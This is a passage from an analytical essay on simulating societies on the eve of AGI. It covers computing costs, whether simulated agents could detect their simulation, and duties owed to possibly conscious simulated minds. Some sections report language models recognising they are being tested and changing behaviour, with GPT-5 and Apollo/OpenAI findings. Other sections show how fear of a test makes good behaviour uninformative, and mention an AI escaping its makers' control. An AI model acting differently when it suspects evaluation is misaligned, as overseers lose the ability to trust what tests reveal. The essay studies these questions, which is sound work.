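If AGI takes the same amount of computing in both worlds, the lag means that a society with just enough computing for its own AGI can follow exact histories no further than 5.7 years before the simulated societies build theirs. To watch them build AGI first, it would have to keep accumulating computers for nearly six years without using them to build AGI itself, and a society capable of that restraint may have less need of the warning.

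### Handing control to a smaller civilization

A reader of Christiano's 2018 essay raised the same problem with his plan to test simulated civilizations and hand the world to a nice one. A civilization that we simulate perfectly must use less computing than we do, and any civilization it simulates must use even less. The reader concluded that exact simulation can pass control only to smaller civilizations.

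A civilization that took over could grow, since it would gain the simulator's computers and the rest of the real world, but nobody would have observed how it behaves at its larger size. The simulator can't exactly recreate Christiano's test for a civilization with computers like ours, so it has to extrapolate from simpler situations. The reader thought this extrapolation would require a real understanding of how alien societies work.

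Stopping the simulation shortly before the aliens hand their affairs over to AI does not entirely solve the problem, because their civilization would already be running large simulations and its members would be thinking about the results. The simulator can't simply leave out those computations, since the people's thinking depends on them.

Christiano agreed that the simulator would need some reasoning beyond simulation, but he was more optimistic about it because the simulator could still sample individuals and groups from a population of at most 100,000. He expected the results of the aliens' experiments to be the hardest to simulate, but the simulator could try the whole range of possible results. And making a person believe they have seen the result of a large computation takes little more computing than simulating the person.

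### Spending less

Christiano's replies combine several ways of saving computation, and they don't all work equally well once AI is involved.

A simulator can leave out detail when only totals matter. It can record how much grain is in a barn without tracking every kernel, for instance. Computers are less forgiving, because one wrong bit can change a program's answer. But the simulator can ignore the physics of a simulated chip and run its programs directly, which gives the same answers as long as the chip works properly. This removes most of the overhead, though the simulator still has to perform the program's own operations. (Coarse detail may also leave traces that the agents could find.)

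Simulating a smaller population greatly reduces the computing needed for brains. At Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per brain, 100,000 people need 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and eight billion need 80,000 times as much. But the computing needed for a training run does not shrink with the population. The largest run in Epoch AI's estimates used as much computing as 100,000 simulated brains would use in two months. If training AGI took 10³⁰ FLOP, which is well within the range of Cotra's estimates, it would use as much computing as those brains would in more than 300 years.

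A population of 100,000 could hardly design chips, staff the factories and also feed everybody. The simulator would have to generate the orders, prices and rumours that reach these people from billions of others who aren't simulated. Cannell thinks large populations are fairly easy to fake, and that even a world with one real agent could be useful. That may be true for testing a mind, but an institution depends on what people expect of one another, so a simulator that fakes most of those people also fakes much of the institution.

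The simulator could also run fewer histories in the final years, which need the most compute. Cannell would prune worlds that are no longer useful and branch new ones from the useful ones. If a simulator carried only 10 of its 100 histories to the end, the lag would shrink by about 1.4 years. To learn how often an outcome occurs, it should choose those 10 at random. If it chose the most promising worlds, the measured frequency would also reflect its own preferences.

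Faking results works well when the agents only read them. Suppose a minister has to decide whether to build a dam, and her advisers run an enormous climate model. The simulator can skip the model and make up the report. It can also rerun the meeting ten times with a different report each time. If she builds the dam every time, the model's result did not matter, and the simulator does not need to run the model. If her decision depends on the report, the reruns at least show which result the simulator needs to compute.

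Results are harder to fake when agents can check them. An engineer who asks a computer for the prime factors of a 600-digit number can check the answer by multiplying them together. If the simulator supplied the number, it may already have the factors. If the engineer chose the number, the simulator has to factor it, alter the engineer's memory, or make the computer break down. A few breakdowns could have little effect, but a society in which every difficult calculation fails would develop very differently.

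### Why a trained AI is hard to fake

The contents of a climate report stay the same however often a minister reads it. Training an AI, however, produces a program that people will question millions of times, build into their factories and use to design the next AI. To fake the result of that training, the simulator needs something that responds as the trained program would have, even in situations nobody has yet thought of.

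Each step of training starts from the network that the previous step produced, and researchers know no general way to skip to the end, though nobody has proved that training is computationally irreducible. Any method that used little computation to get the finished program's behaviour could also be used to make the AI, so developers have good reason to look for one.

Whoever runs the simulation may be years ahead of the agents and have already found such a method. They could then give the agents a program as capable as the one the agents tried to build, using much less computing. But equally capable programs can have different goals, just as an agent on the island could reach water without seeking it. The agents' choice of training data, their haste and the warnings they ignored might all affect their AI's goals. If whoever runs the simulation substitutes another program, none of these things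 can affect its goals, and they have in effect decided for the society whether its AI is safe.

Training a smaller version and extrapolating from it has the same weakness. AI developers can often predict how a model's average error will fall as they use more computing power, but they have no comparable method for predicting the model's goals.

A simulator can sometimes train fewer models without changing the result. If two histories are identical up to a vote, it can train each model built before the vote once and use it in both. After the histories diverge, the companies are likely to use different data and make different mistakes, so each new model needs its own training run.

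Faked AIs are still useful for studying how a society reacts. For example, the deceptive prototype in the comparison of united and divided worlds only has to be convincing until the engineers discover the deception and the leaders decide whether to stop. Researchers could also give one copy of a society a loyal AI and another copy a treacherous one. They would learn how the society handles each AI, but not which one it would have built.

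Exact simulation therefore takes much less computing if it covers only the years before AGI. With fivefold annual growth, stopping a year before AGI removes 80% of the agents' machine computing, and stopping three years before removes more than 99%. Each year cut from the end also offsets one year of the simulator's lag. Leaving aside the factors this example ignores, a simulator that has just gathered enough computing for AGI could run its 100 histories in real time until 5.7 years before the simulated agents reach AGI.

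If humanity built AGI at the start of 2030, a simulated history on the same timetable would have to stop in the spring of 2024. By then the main AI companies were already competing, and the European Parliament had just approved a law on AI. Researchers could learn a lot from a thousand societies at that stage, including who controls the computers and whether rivals can make lasting agreements. They could also change the leaders' circumstances to test what they want. But they would miss the years in which AI systems do much of the research and leaders come to depend on their advice. A society's goals might change considerably in those years, and predicting how would require the kind of extrapolation that Christiano's reader doubted anyone could do.

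## Whether the agents could find out, and how that would change the results

By the time a simulated society trains AI, its engineers will have spent years testing programs in artificial worlds, and some will probably ask whether they live in one themselves. Simulation awareness is an agent's belief, held with some probability, that someone else runs its world. If this belief changes what agents do, the people running the simulation can draw wrong conclusions from its history.

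Four things have to come together before that happens:

- **The agents have the idea.** A farmer in a world without machines may never think of it.
- **They have evidence.** A student who has read about simulations may see no sign that she lives in one.
- **They think they know what the simulators want.** A physicist who finds a sign may have no clue whether the simulators reward generosity or only study the weather.
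- **They act on it.** A minister who is convinced of all this may still do whatever wins the next election.

### Looking for a grid

Physicists already simulate regions of our universe a few times as wide as a proton to calculate the force that holds atomic nuclei together. In these simulations, they replace space and time with a grid of points. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, asked what we would observe if the whole universe were simulated on a cubic grid of this kind.

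A cubic grid has preferred directions, since a step along an edge differs from a step along a diagonal. A particle's energy would therefore depend slightly on its direction of travel as well as on the size of its momentum, which is all that matters in ordinary physics for a given kind of particle. The effect is tiny for particles whose wavelength is much longer than the grid spacing, and it grows as their energy rises and their wavelength shrinks. The grid also sets a maximum energy, which is higher for finer grids. Cosmic rays are therefore the best place to look, since they include the most energetic particles ever recorded.

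Cosmic rays already have an energy limit with an ordinary cause. Very energetic protons lose energy when they collide with the faint microwave radiation that fills space. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology in the universe, puts this limit at around 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts and describes the test as a search for a limit that varies with direction.

A grid would cap the energy of cosmic rays, and Beane and colleagues reason that this cap can't be lower than the limit we observe. The grid's points must therefore be at most about 10⁻²⁷ metres apart, less than a trillionth of the width of a proton. If the spacing is close to that, the most energetic cosmic rays should arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. If it is much finer, collisions with the cosmic microwave background remove the rays that would have revealed the grid. Precise measurements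 of electrons and muons, their heavier relatives, give limits on the spacing that are hundreds to thousands of times weaker.

All this assumes that the simulators use a cubic grid and the simplest calculation method. Physicists already know how to correct for many of the errors a grid causes, and Beane and colleagues think that only the very earliest simulators would fail to do so. Beane and colleagues still see a chance of discovery, because simulators with finite resources can't make the grid spacing zero. In present calculations of nuclear forces, the computing required grows with the sixth power of the grid's fineness, so a grid ten times finer takes a million times as much.

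If simulated agents found that their world was a grid, they might not conclude much from it. The creatures in the Harvard experiments live on square cells, and if they could do physics, they would discover the cells almost at once. But they would have no reason to expect a real world to be smooth. An observation supports the simulation hypothesis only if it is more likely in a simulated world than in a real one, and agents who have seen only one world have to guess what the other kind is like.

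*The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008) argues that the simulation hypothesis seems useless unless someone finds a "bug" in reality or a property that only a simulation could have. That may be a fair rule for physicists, but a belief can change what a society does even if nothing confirms it.

### Could anyone afford to run it?

Agents could also ask whether a simulation of their world is possible at all. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, does this for ours. He starts from physical limits on how much information a region can hold and how much energy it takes to process it, and applies them to three cases:

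- **The visible universe in full detail**, down to the Planck length, the smallest scale in present physics. Storing the data would take more energy than the universe contains.
- **The Earth in full detail.** Just starting the simulation would take as much energy as turning all the matter in a globular cluster, a dense ball of stars, into energy. Each further time step would take about as much again.
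- **The Earth in coarse detail.** Here the simulation only has to be fine enough to reproduce the most energetic neutrinos that a detector at the South Pole has observed after they crossed the planet. Storing the data takes only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. But even a black hole used as the fastest possible computer would need geological ages to simulate one second.

Vazza concludes that nobody in a universe like ours could simulate ours, but he accepts that someone in a universe with different physics might. When he varied six physical constants at random, each over 20 orders of magnitude, he found combinations that made the coarse simulation feasible, but their values were very far from ours. If the outer world has entirely different laws, he thinks we cannot test the simulation hypothesis. For example, a conscious character in Pac-Man would measure energy in Power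 Pellets and never guess that gravity or a third dimension existed.

In a commentary in the same journal, Edge and Brown (2026) object that even the coarse case demands far too much. The simulation that Bostrom described in 2003 only has to keep people from noticing irregularities. It can leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic events when somebody looks. For the neutrinos, the simulator would only have to produce the right readings at the detector. Edge and Brown make their case at more length in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*.

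Vazza briefly considers simulating only people's brains, but he thinks the simulator would soon have to return to a detailed planet if many people shared a consistent world and did experiments in it. Edge and Brown reply that he asserts this without showing it, and they are right that his calculations don't require the simulator to compute rock that nobody is examining. But Bostrom himself allowed an exception for devices that people build to exploit microscopic events and whose results they can check. Computers are such devices. A simulator could fool a society with telescopes using little computation, but would need much more to fool one with large data centres.

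The same calculation could lead simulated agents to conclude wrongly that they aren't simulated. Suppose their simulation leaves out chemistry, as JaxLife does. The agents would work out how much computation it takes to simulate their world using only the physics they know, and might prove that nobody could do it. But the proof would hold only for simulators whose own world had the same limited physics.

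### An argument from numbers

Bostrom's 2003 argument needs no physical trace. White (2015), in *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization*, gives its conclusion as three propositions, at least one of which must be true:

1. Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches technological maturity.
2. Hardly any mature civilizations want to run many simulations of their ancestors.
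3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

The first of the argument's four steps is that a computer would have experiences like ours if it reproduced the workings of a brain in enough detail, for instance down to the individual connections between neurons. The second is that a mature civilization could run a great many simulated histories full of such minds.

The third step counts people. Let *f* be the fraction of civilizations that mature and run such simulations, and *N* the average number of histories each of them runs. If a simulated history has as many people as a real one, the simulated share of all these people is

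*fN* / (*fN* + 1).

If one civilization in a thousand runs a million histories, *fN* is 1,000 and about 99.9% of people are simulated. If only one in a trillion does, *fN* is a millionth and almost nobody is simulated. The last premise is that people with no other information about whether they are simulated should set their probability of being simulated equal to the share of people who are.

Critics dispute each step of this argument. Someone who thinks that no program can be conscious will reject the first premise and conclude that they are not simulated. But even if no program can be conscious, simulated agents could still reason about their situation and change their behaviour, which would alter the simulated history.

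White reports the philosopher Jonathan Birch's objection to the second premise. Bostrom relies on what we have learned about computers, but if we live in a simulation, that evidence comes from inside it and may be no guide to the computers outside. White answers that Birch assumes the simulators have a motive to deceive, whereas scientists who run a simulation to learn something would want it to resemble reality in the ways that matter to them. This reply works well for a simulated history whose makers want to learn about real civilizations, but badly for Cannell's worlds, where agents study magic.

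In 2011, Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki added a condition that the counting also needs. As White describes it, civilizations that run simulations must not be too heavily outnumbered by those that don't.

People who accept the argument can still doubt that they are simulated, because one of its first two propositions may be true instead. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* reports that Bostrom puts the probability that we are simulated at about 20%, while the headline of Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* gives odds of about 50–50.

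If the agents in a simulated history start a project to simulate a thousand societies on the eve of AGI, they learn that at least one civilization like theirs runs such simulations, which is evidence we still lack. They should then raise their estimate of *fN*. The people simulating them should do the same, because anyone who runs this experiment gains a reason to suspect that they are part of one.

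### Why someone would simulate this moment

*Our Reality*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests why someone might choose to simulate a society that is about to build AGI, which Bostrom does not explain in his argument. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might escape its makers' control and spread through space in pursuit of a goal they would have found worthless. It would expect to meet other superintelligences and would want to know their goals in advance, so that it could decide how many resources to put into weapons and which of them it could trade with.

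Most of these rivals would have begun as AIs built by evolved species. Evolved minds vary less than possible AIs do, so the superintelligence simulates many evolved species to see what sort of AI each is about to build. It would probably stop each simulation before that AI is built, because running a rival superintelligence would be dangerous and take a lot of computation. According to the essay, we probably live in one of these simulations.

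The essay lists about twenty observations in favour of its hypothesis. One is that we live just before AGI, which would be a strange coincidence if AGI is the most important event in history. Others are that we see no aliens and that the world contains a great deal of suffering, which an indifferent AI would not bother to remove. Some of the observations are weak evidence. The essay counts the complexity of the world as support, since an accurate model would need it, but also counts the simplicity of physical laws, since simple laws take little computation to run. It admits that the two conflict, and a hypothesis that would fit either observation gains little support from them.

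One commenter pointed out that engineers do not simulate cars molecule by molecule. Similarly, a superintelligence could probably learn what it needs from much simpler models, perhaps with no conscious beings in them. The essay lists this possibility among its own reasons for doubt. It also concedes that superintelligences may be able to predict one another using game theory, or may be so rare that they never meet.

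Whether or not the essay is right about our world, someone in a simulated history could write the same essay and be nearly right. Its predictions would then be useful to the agents. One is that the simulation will end or restart once they lose control to an AI or ensure they never build one. Another is that glitches will appear mainly where they can't affect AI development, so an OpenAI employee is less likely to notice one than an employee of a malaria charity.

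A simulator could use that second prediction to save computation. It would keep the world flawless for the few thousand agents who influence AI and use less computation for everyone else. The risk is that someone outside that group could notice a glitch and give an AI researcher a convincing account of it.

### Worlds that look invented

A page on the website If Anyone Builds It argues that an advanced AI could tell reality from an artificial world by how well the world explains what it contains, including the AI. In our world, the laws of physics and the evolution of primates explain how someone came to build an AI, whereas the rules of Minecraft don't explain how one came to be in the game. Real physics is also simple enough to look like a complete world, while Minecraft with an AI in it would look like a game that an AI had been added to.

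Measuring a world by the length of the shortest program that produces it makes this more exact. A common rule in the theory of inference halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit it takes to write down. If the agents' world has special rules for every plant and tool, its laws might take 100,000 bits. The agents could instead hypothesize that someone in a simpler world, with laws of 5,000 bits, wrote the laws of theirs. If it takes another 20,000 bits to single out this one program from everything else that happens in the simpler world, the total is 25,000 bits. Under this rule, the hypothesis that someone wrote their laws is by far the better explanation.

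If the agents' own laws took only 5,000 bits, the same comparison would favour a real world, because the outer world and its programmer would only add to the length. (All these figures are invented.)

A simulator could therefore avoid suspicion by choosing a few simple laws and letting everything else develop from them, but this way of building a world takes the most computation. Every way of cutting detail adds an exception to the laws. If the simulator starts with ready-made animals, the agents will find no fossils of their ancestors, which is why Christiano wanted to supply some.

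The page on If Anyone Builds It gives two further clues. Reality contains far more computing power than an AI needs to run. In a simulation short of memory, agents who keep building data centres will eventually reach a scale at which the machines fail for no reason they can find. Reality also reacts in detail to what happens in it. After a superintelligent AI makes a clever trade on the stock market, a billion human trades respond over the next day, and according to the page that response would be very hard to fake. This test could expose a simulator that models 100,000 people and invents the prices set by everyone else.

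These clues are less decisive for minds that have never known another world. The length of the shortest program depends partly on the language it is written in, and the agents would have developed their languages to describe their own world. If trees have always talked, a talking tree may seem simple to them. They could only discover how arbitrary it is by finding the more basic laws and seeing that talking trees don't follow from them.

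### Cannell's case for ignorance

*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* presents the opposite view, that agents in a well-designed world would not discover they were in a simulation. Cannell's main reasons are that the agents would lack the words and concepts needed to suspect it, such as computation and simulation, and that their senses and thoughts would fit the physics of their own world. An agent raised in a cartoon could see only cartoons, and would have no more reason to accept our world as real than we have to accept one with four dimensions of space.

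Cannell doesn't think intelligence would make up for this. If Einstein had grown up in a village around 400 BCE, he might at best have become another Plato, and more likely a farmer. Cannell grants that Plato and the Gnostics came vaguely close to the idea of a simulated world, and that a superintelligence might infer the rough shape of the outer world from one short lifetime of observations. But it would need about as much computing power as a whole civilization has, and the simulators would notice.

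This argument is good for the low-technology worlds Cannell has in mind, but it fails for a simulated history that runs up to AGI, because agents can't build AI without the concept of computation. They will write programs, train them in artificial environments and very likely play video games. Their senses no longer keep them ignorant either, since they can suspect that an outer world exists without picturing it. Cannell notes that hiding the simulation generally gets harder as a world's technology advances. So his agents' ignorance could last through nearly all of a simulated history and end a few decades before AGI, in the period researchers most want to see.

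A simulator could try to suppress the idea that the agents might be in a simulation, for instance by making every philosopher who thinks of it lose interest. This would produce a society that has large computers but isn't curious about them, which may be a poor guide to any real society.

Cannell fears that religions of judgement would make selfish agents look altruistic. Agents can believe that life is a test long before they have computers, so this problem can arise much earlier. The simulators could inspect a believer's thoughts to find out why the believer is kind, but Cannell expects this to take too many resources to do for every important decision.

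An afterlife whose rewards depend on something other than kindness would distort his test less. In the Aztec religion, for example, warriors who died in battle joined the sun, and people who drowned or were struck by lightning had a paradise of their own. He takes some hope from Confucianism, which was not much concerned with an afterlife, and from the variety of views among the Greek philosophers.

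Religion is less of a problem for a simulated history than for Cannell, who wants to know whether a design of mind is altruistic without any reward. Researchers who study how societies approach AGI want those societies to have whatever religions they would really have. If fear of judgement makes the founders of AI companies more careful, that is a legitimate finding, provided the agents came to their religion without help from the simulator.

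### Hiding the evidence

Simulators have more ways to keep a secret than human conspirators do. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that they could edit the memories of anyone who noticed an anomaly, or rewind a few seconds and rerun events so that nobody noticed it. A commenter on *Our Reality* adds that simulators could run the world crudely, fill in details when somebody needs them, and alter any memories that don't fit.

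The simulator's ability to edit the agents' memories weakens every physical test. If a test finds no trace of a simulation, there may be none, or the simulator may have erased the agents' memory of it. But such edits also damage the experiment they are meant to protect. Bostrom (2024) notes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that the purpose of a simulation may require the simulator not to interfere.

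Discarding the histories in which agents find out biases the results. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 societies are curious enough to find a flaw in the simulation. Without the flaw, 60% of these societies would pause AI research, compared with 30% of the others, so the correct figure for all 1,000 is 42%. Researchers who discard the 400 curious societies would report 30%.

Repairing the flaw and restarting the same 400 histories from an earlier point would avoid this. Doing so would take extra computing, and whoever runs the simulation would have to find out that the agents had noticed something, which may be difficult if the agents keep it to themselves.

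### What today's models notice

Language-model agents know what a simulation is from the first step, because their models learned from text that includes science fiction, philosophy and a great deal about testing AI. They also act on that knowledge at least sometimes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined GPT-5 for OpenAI, and If Anyone Builds It quotes its finding that the model "sometimes reasons about the fact that it is being tested" and can change its approach to suit the kind of test.

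Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that the share of cases in which a model reasoned that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. This was only one run, and a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. GPT-4o attacked less often once Masumori and Ikegami told it that it was playing a simulation game, possibly because it suspected a test.

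A language model can notice that it is being tested more easily than evolved agents could discover that their universe is a simulation. The model has read about many tests, and a tester's prompt often contains something unnatural, such as a password left in plain view. Evolved agents would have no comparable clues, because they have never seen the simulators' other work or read about it in text from outside their world. An evolved society may therefore behave naturally for most of its history, whereas agents in a language-model society could suspect a test and change their behavior from the start.

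### When good behaviour stops being evidence

Suppose that a company in a simulated world has promised to share its safety research with its rivals. It doesn't care about them. Breaking the promise gains it 10 if nobody is testing it. If simulators are testing it and punish cheats, it loses 90. Let *t* be the probability it assigns to such a test. The expected gain from breaking the promise is

10(1 − *t*) − 90*t* = 10 − 100*t*.

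This is positive only if *t* is below 10%. Above that, the company keeps its promise and looks exactly like one that cares about its rivals.

The probability *t* is lower than the probability of living in a simulation, because *t* also requires that the simulators care about promises. If the company puts the chance of a simulation at 20%, as Bostrom does, and thinks 30% of simulators would punish cheats, *t* is 6% and the company cheats. If it thinks 60% would, *t* is 12% and it doesn't cheat.

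People disagree about what simulators would want. According to the page on If Anyone Builds It, there is no particular reason to think they would favour AIs that treat humans well. It compares the worry to other remote possibilities, such as aliens who would be upset if an AI spared us. Bostrom is more hopeful, and argues in his 2024 manuscript that powerful beings elsewhere, possibly including simulators, may share norms that weaker civilizations would be prudent to respect. A commenter on *Our Reality* said that if a superintelligence is studying us to prepare for our AI, it is not obvious which conclusions we would want it to draw.

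The threshold also depends on how much the company could gain. If it could gain 810 by seizing control of the world and the penalty is still 90, the threshold is 810/900, or 90%. At a *t* of 12%, it would therefore share its research but also take over the world. The researchers can infer little from its good behaviour in small matters about what it would do with an AGI, unless the company expects larger penalties for worse acts.

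How much good behaviour proves depends on how many selfish societies are above their threshold. Imagine that half of all societies are generous and always behave well, and the other half are selfish and behave well only when they fear a test:

| Selfish societies that fear a test enough to behave | Chance that a well-behaved society is generous |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 30% | 77% |
| All | 50% |

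In the last row, we learn nothing from good behaviour, because half the societies were generous to begin with. Christiano's test for niceness has this problem if he wants successors who will stay generous after they learn that their new world is real.

Bad behaviour is better evidence than good behaviour, because a society that cheats while it fears a test would probably cheat without one. But the belief that the world is simulated might also cause bad behaviour. White notes that the word "simulation" can suggest that nothing matters, including other people's suffering. A general who decides that the enemy's soldiers aren't real may order an attack he would never have ordered otherwise.

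### Which findings survive

A simulation would be less accurate if none of its agents suspected they were simulated. In the discussion of *Our Reality*, one reader argued that a simulation loses its value if the people in it know they are simulated. Another replied that real civilizations about to build AGI are in much the same position, because many of their most influential members may conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that they are simulated, and this may affect the AI they build.

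So the researchers have to worry about any suspicion of being simulated beyond what a real society would have. Real people can also read a good philosophical argument that they are simulated, but they don't have evidence like square cells, missing fossils and a data centre that always fails at the same size.

| Finding | Does it survive suspicion? |
|---|---|
| How early institutions such as money or law arose | Yes, if the agents did not yet have the idea |
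| That a certain outcome is possible | Usually, if a real society could have reached it with the beliefs it would have |
| A difference between two kinds of society | Only if suspicion affects both kinds equally |
| How often societies pause AI research | Only if the agents are about as suspicious as real people would be |
| That a society would treat others well once it had an AGI | No, if it thinks that someone may be testing it |

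Recognising the test could distort the comparison of how united and divided worlds react to a deceptive prototype. A world government might have one large intelligence agency that notices how neatly timed the deception is, while divided states are too busy watching one another to notice. The united worlds would then stop more often partly because they had recognised a test.

A society that expects its world to end at AGI might pause AI to stay alive, and the researchers would record the pause as caution about AI. A commenter on *Our Reality* proposed such a pause, for a limited time, so that the simulation would have to wait. Some commenters thought that breaking out of the simulation would be worth more than saving the simulated world, so a society might even put its best engineers to work on escaping instead.

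Researchers could measure the effect of agents suspecting they are simulated by copying a world some years before AGI. In one copy, a famous scientist publishes the argument that their world is a simulation. In the other, she publishes something equally interesting on an unrelated topic. If the same proportion of companies keep their promises in both copies, suspicion probably was not the reason they kept them. If many more do so in the first copy, some of them kept their promises because they thought simulators might be watching.

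The comparison works only if the idea is still fairly new. If everybody in the society already knows the argument, one more article changes little, and the researchers would have to go back to a time before anyone thought of it. Publishing it might also make no difference because the agents would do much the same whether their world was simulated or not, as one commenter on the essay said he would.

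## What would be owed to the simulated agents

Copying a simulated world to test the effect of an article uses only computing time if the agents feel nothing, but if they can feel, every copy adds billions of people who can go hungry, grieve and die. Agents are more likely to feel as simulations improve, because the detail that gives them human-like goals and institutions may also give them experiences.

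Evolving a society also requires failure and death. In a population of steady size, two parents have on average two offspring that go on to breed. If they produce a hundred, the other 98 die young or leave no descendants. A simulator who helped all hundred to breed would stop selection.

### Could the agents suffer?

The case for moral concern needs three premises: that experience can arise in a computation, that a simulation detailed enough for human-like societies is detailed enough for experience, and that suffering in a simulation matters as much as suffering anywhere else.

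The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the brain. Critics reply that simulating a storm doesn't make a computer wet, and that consciousness may likewise need something physical that brains have and computers only simulate. No theory of consciousness is good enough to settle this. Even if Chalmers is right about perfect copies of brains, his claim may not extend to the much simpler networks that a simulation with limited resources would use.

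Perhaps those networks could support a society without feeling anything. Language-model agents already vote and trade, and nobody simulated a brain to make them. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) thinks developers could use existing technology to produce a crude society of tens of thousands of minds, by scaling up strategy games and giving the characters some rudimentary thinking. He considers it much less clear that anyone can build simulations with conscious minds.

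Evolved agents are a more worrying case. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, lists four things that a system needs in order to suffer:

- conscious experience
- a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own
- states that it wants to end
- an inability to experience those states as mere representations, so that pain seems directly real

Metzinger doesn't claim that the four conditions together are enough for suffering. Engineers could in principle leave one out. For example, an agent that experienced its self-model as only a model might notice a frustrated wish without suffering from it. But this takes extra computation, so Metzinger thinks evolution rarely produced such minds. He also thinks suffering made evolution very efficient, because an animal that can't detach from its pain has to learn to avoid it. Selection in a simulated world might favour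 suffering for the same reasons, even if no simulator intended it.

Metzinger cites the philosopher Peter Singer's principle that like suffering counts alike, whoever has it. Someone might object that people in the outermost world matter more, or that people in a brief simulation matter less. Chalmers asks us to imagine that we are the simulated ones. He thinks our simulators would not be right to kill five of us to save one of their own. Simulators may still have special duties to their own people, as parents have to their children, but those duties don't permit harming others just to see what happens.

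Chalmers disagrees with Singer that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to matter morally. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", conscious beings who feel no pleasure or pain but still think and pursue aims, and finds it monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. If he is right, breeding agents that feel no pain would not free the people running a simulation from all obligations to them.

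### Mind crime and the call for a ban

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom introduced the term mind crime for the mistreatment of minds inside a computer. An AI that wants to predict how people behave might simulate them in such detail that they are conscious, put them through whatever it wants to test, and then delete them. The harm happens entirely inside the machine, so sealing the AI off from the world does nothing to prevent it. (The term has since spread. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, Nathan Rourke's 2025 book *Mind Crime* applies it to the abuse, exploitation and suffering of digital minds in general.)

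Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that the harm depends on whether the model is a person, not on whether it is the same person as someone outside the simulation. A simulated history could therefore be a mind crime even if its inhabitants resembled nobody who ever lived. Arbital also warns that an AI could create such people just by thinking in enough detail about how intelligent life might arise on other planets.

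Metzinger calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. A project to evolve human-level agents would fall under the ban. He argues that nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons, and that the increase from artificial consciousness could be enormous and irreversible. Without a good theory of consciousness, or of suffering in anything but animals, nobody can calculate how likely that increase is. He describes biological evolution as the first explosion of suffering on this planet, and a simulated history would deliberately repeat that process.

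Governments could lift the ban early or extend it, depending on what researchers learn about suffering. Metzinger admits that this research might produce the first artificial suffering.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that his argument rests on a category error, and interprets him as predicting an explosion of human-like suffering. His claim is more cautious, since he allows that there may be no conscious machines for centuries and that their suffering might be quite unlike ours.

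A deeper disagreement is about values. Metzinger assumes that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Someone who gives them equal weight could accept a simulated world in which most lives are good, and Chalmers argues in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that a good life in a simulation is possible. But Metzinger notes that natural selection shaped our moods to benefit our genes, often at the expense of our quality of life.

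### Acting without knowing

People may create conscious agents without realising it. Saad gives a 60% probability that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible if technological progress does not halt in the next century. If they do, he gives a 40% chance that people will run thousands of them without believing that anyone inside is conscious. Together, these figures imply a 24% chance of a mistake on that scale.

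*The Interests of Digital Minds* compares the situation to two pest exterminators about to release gas into a sealed building. One thinks he heard knocking inside, but it may have been the wind, so the other says they should start. But uncertainty is a reason to take precautions, especially easy ones. Someone running a simulation could, for example, save agents instead of deleting them and limit how long pain can last.

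Precautions are harder to take when they conflict with human safety. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that morally acceptable AI development should avoid both creating unaligned AIs that threaten humanity and mistreating AIs that deserve moral consideration. Cannell would protect humanity by confining his agents and keeping them ignorant of where they live. If the agents are conscious, protecting humanity this way risks mistreating them. Saad suggests that simulated tests could be more ethical than real ones if they reduced participants' suffering or allowed them to consent, but agents can't consent to a test that works only if they don't know about it.

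### Whether to start

Chalmers notes that cosmologists simulate galaxies without asking an ethics board, and he thinks simulating the evolution of plants would hardly be different. Ethical concerns begin with animals. Cotra's estimate includes 10²¹ worm-like animals alive at any one time over 10¹⁶ seconds. If each lives for 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, one history contains 10³¹ animal lives, compared with about 10¹¹ human ones. Even if each worm has only a one-in-a-million chance of feeling anything, and a feeling worm's life counts for a millionth of a human life, the worms would still outweigh the humans by a hundred million to one.

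The calculation suggests that most of what is at stake could lie in the evolution that comes before any society, although many people distrust arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by huge numbers. Starting with ape-like animals would avoid most of that evolution, but the simulator would then have to design the animals' goals.

The number of runs also matters, because runs of one simulator share its errors and each new one adds less evidence. If the correlation between runs were 0.1, the last 900 of 1,000 histories would contain 90% of the lives but add less evidence than one independent run. Anyone who thinks the agents might suffer should therefore stop at 100 runs or fewer and put the remaining effort into building a different simulator.

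### Whether to intervene in a catastrophe

When a plague breaks out in a simulated world, the simulator is more than a bystander, because it made a world in which plagues can happen and it can stop the plague.

Stepping in could reveal the simulation and would change the history the researchers want to study. There may also be moral reasons to hold back. Bostrom imagines parents who could inject their child with a serum guaranteed to make the child want to take over the family farm. They might refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy, even though they hope the child will choose the farm. Respect for autonomy is a good reason not to control what simulated agents decide, but it does little to justify letting them die of plague, since parents who would never use the serum would still pull their child out of a river.

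A simulator could rule out some catastrophes in advance by making a world whose diseases are never deadly. No agent would see a miracle, because the laws would be the same for everyone at all times. But such a world would be a worse guide to ours, where disease has toppled governments.

The simulator could also copy each agent into a safe world at the moment of death. This would in effect give the agents an afterlife without changing the simulated history. The dying would still feel pain and the survivors would still grieve, and storing the copies would take a great deal of computer memory.

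### Whether stopping a run is killing

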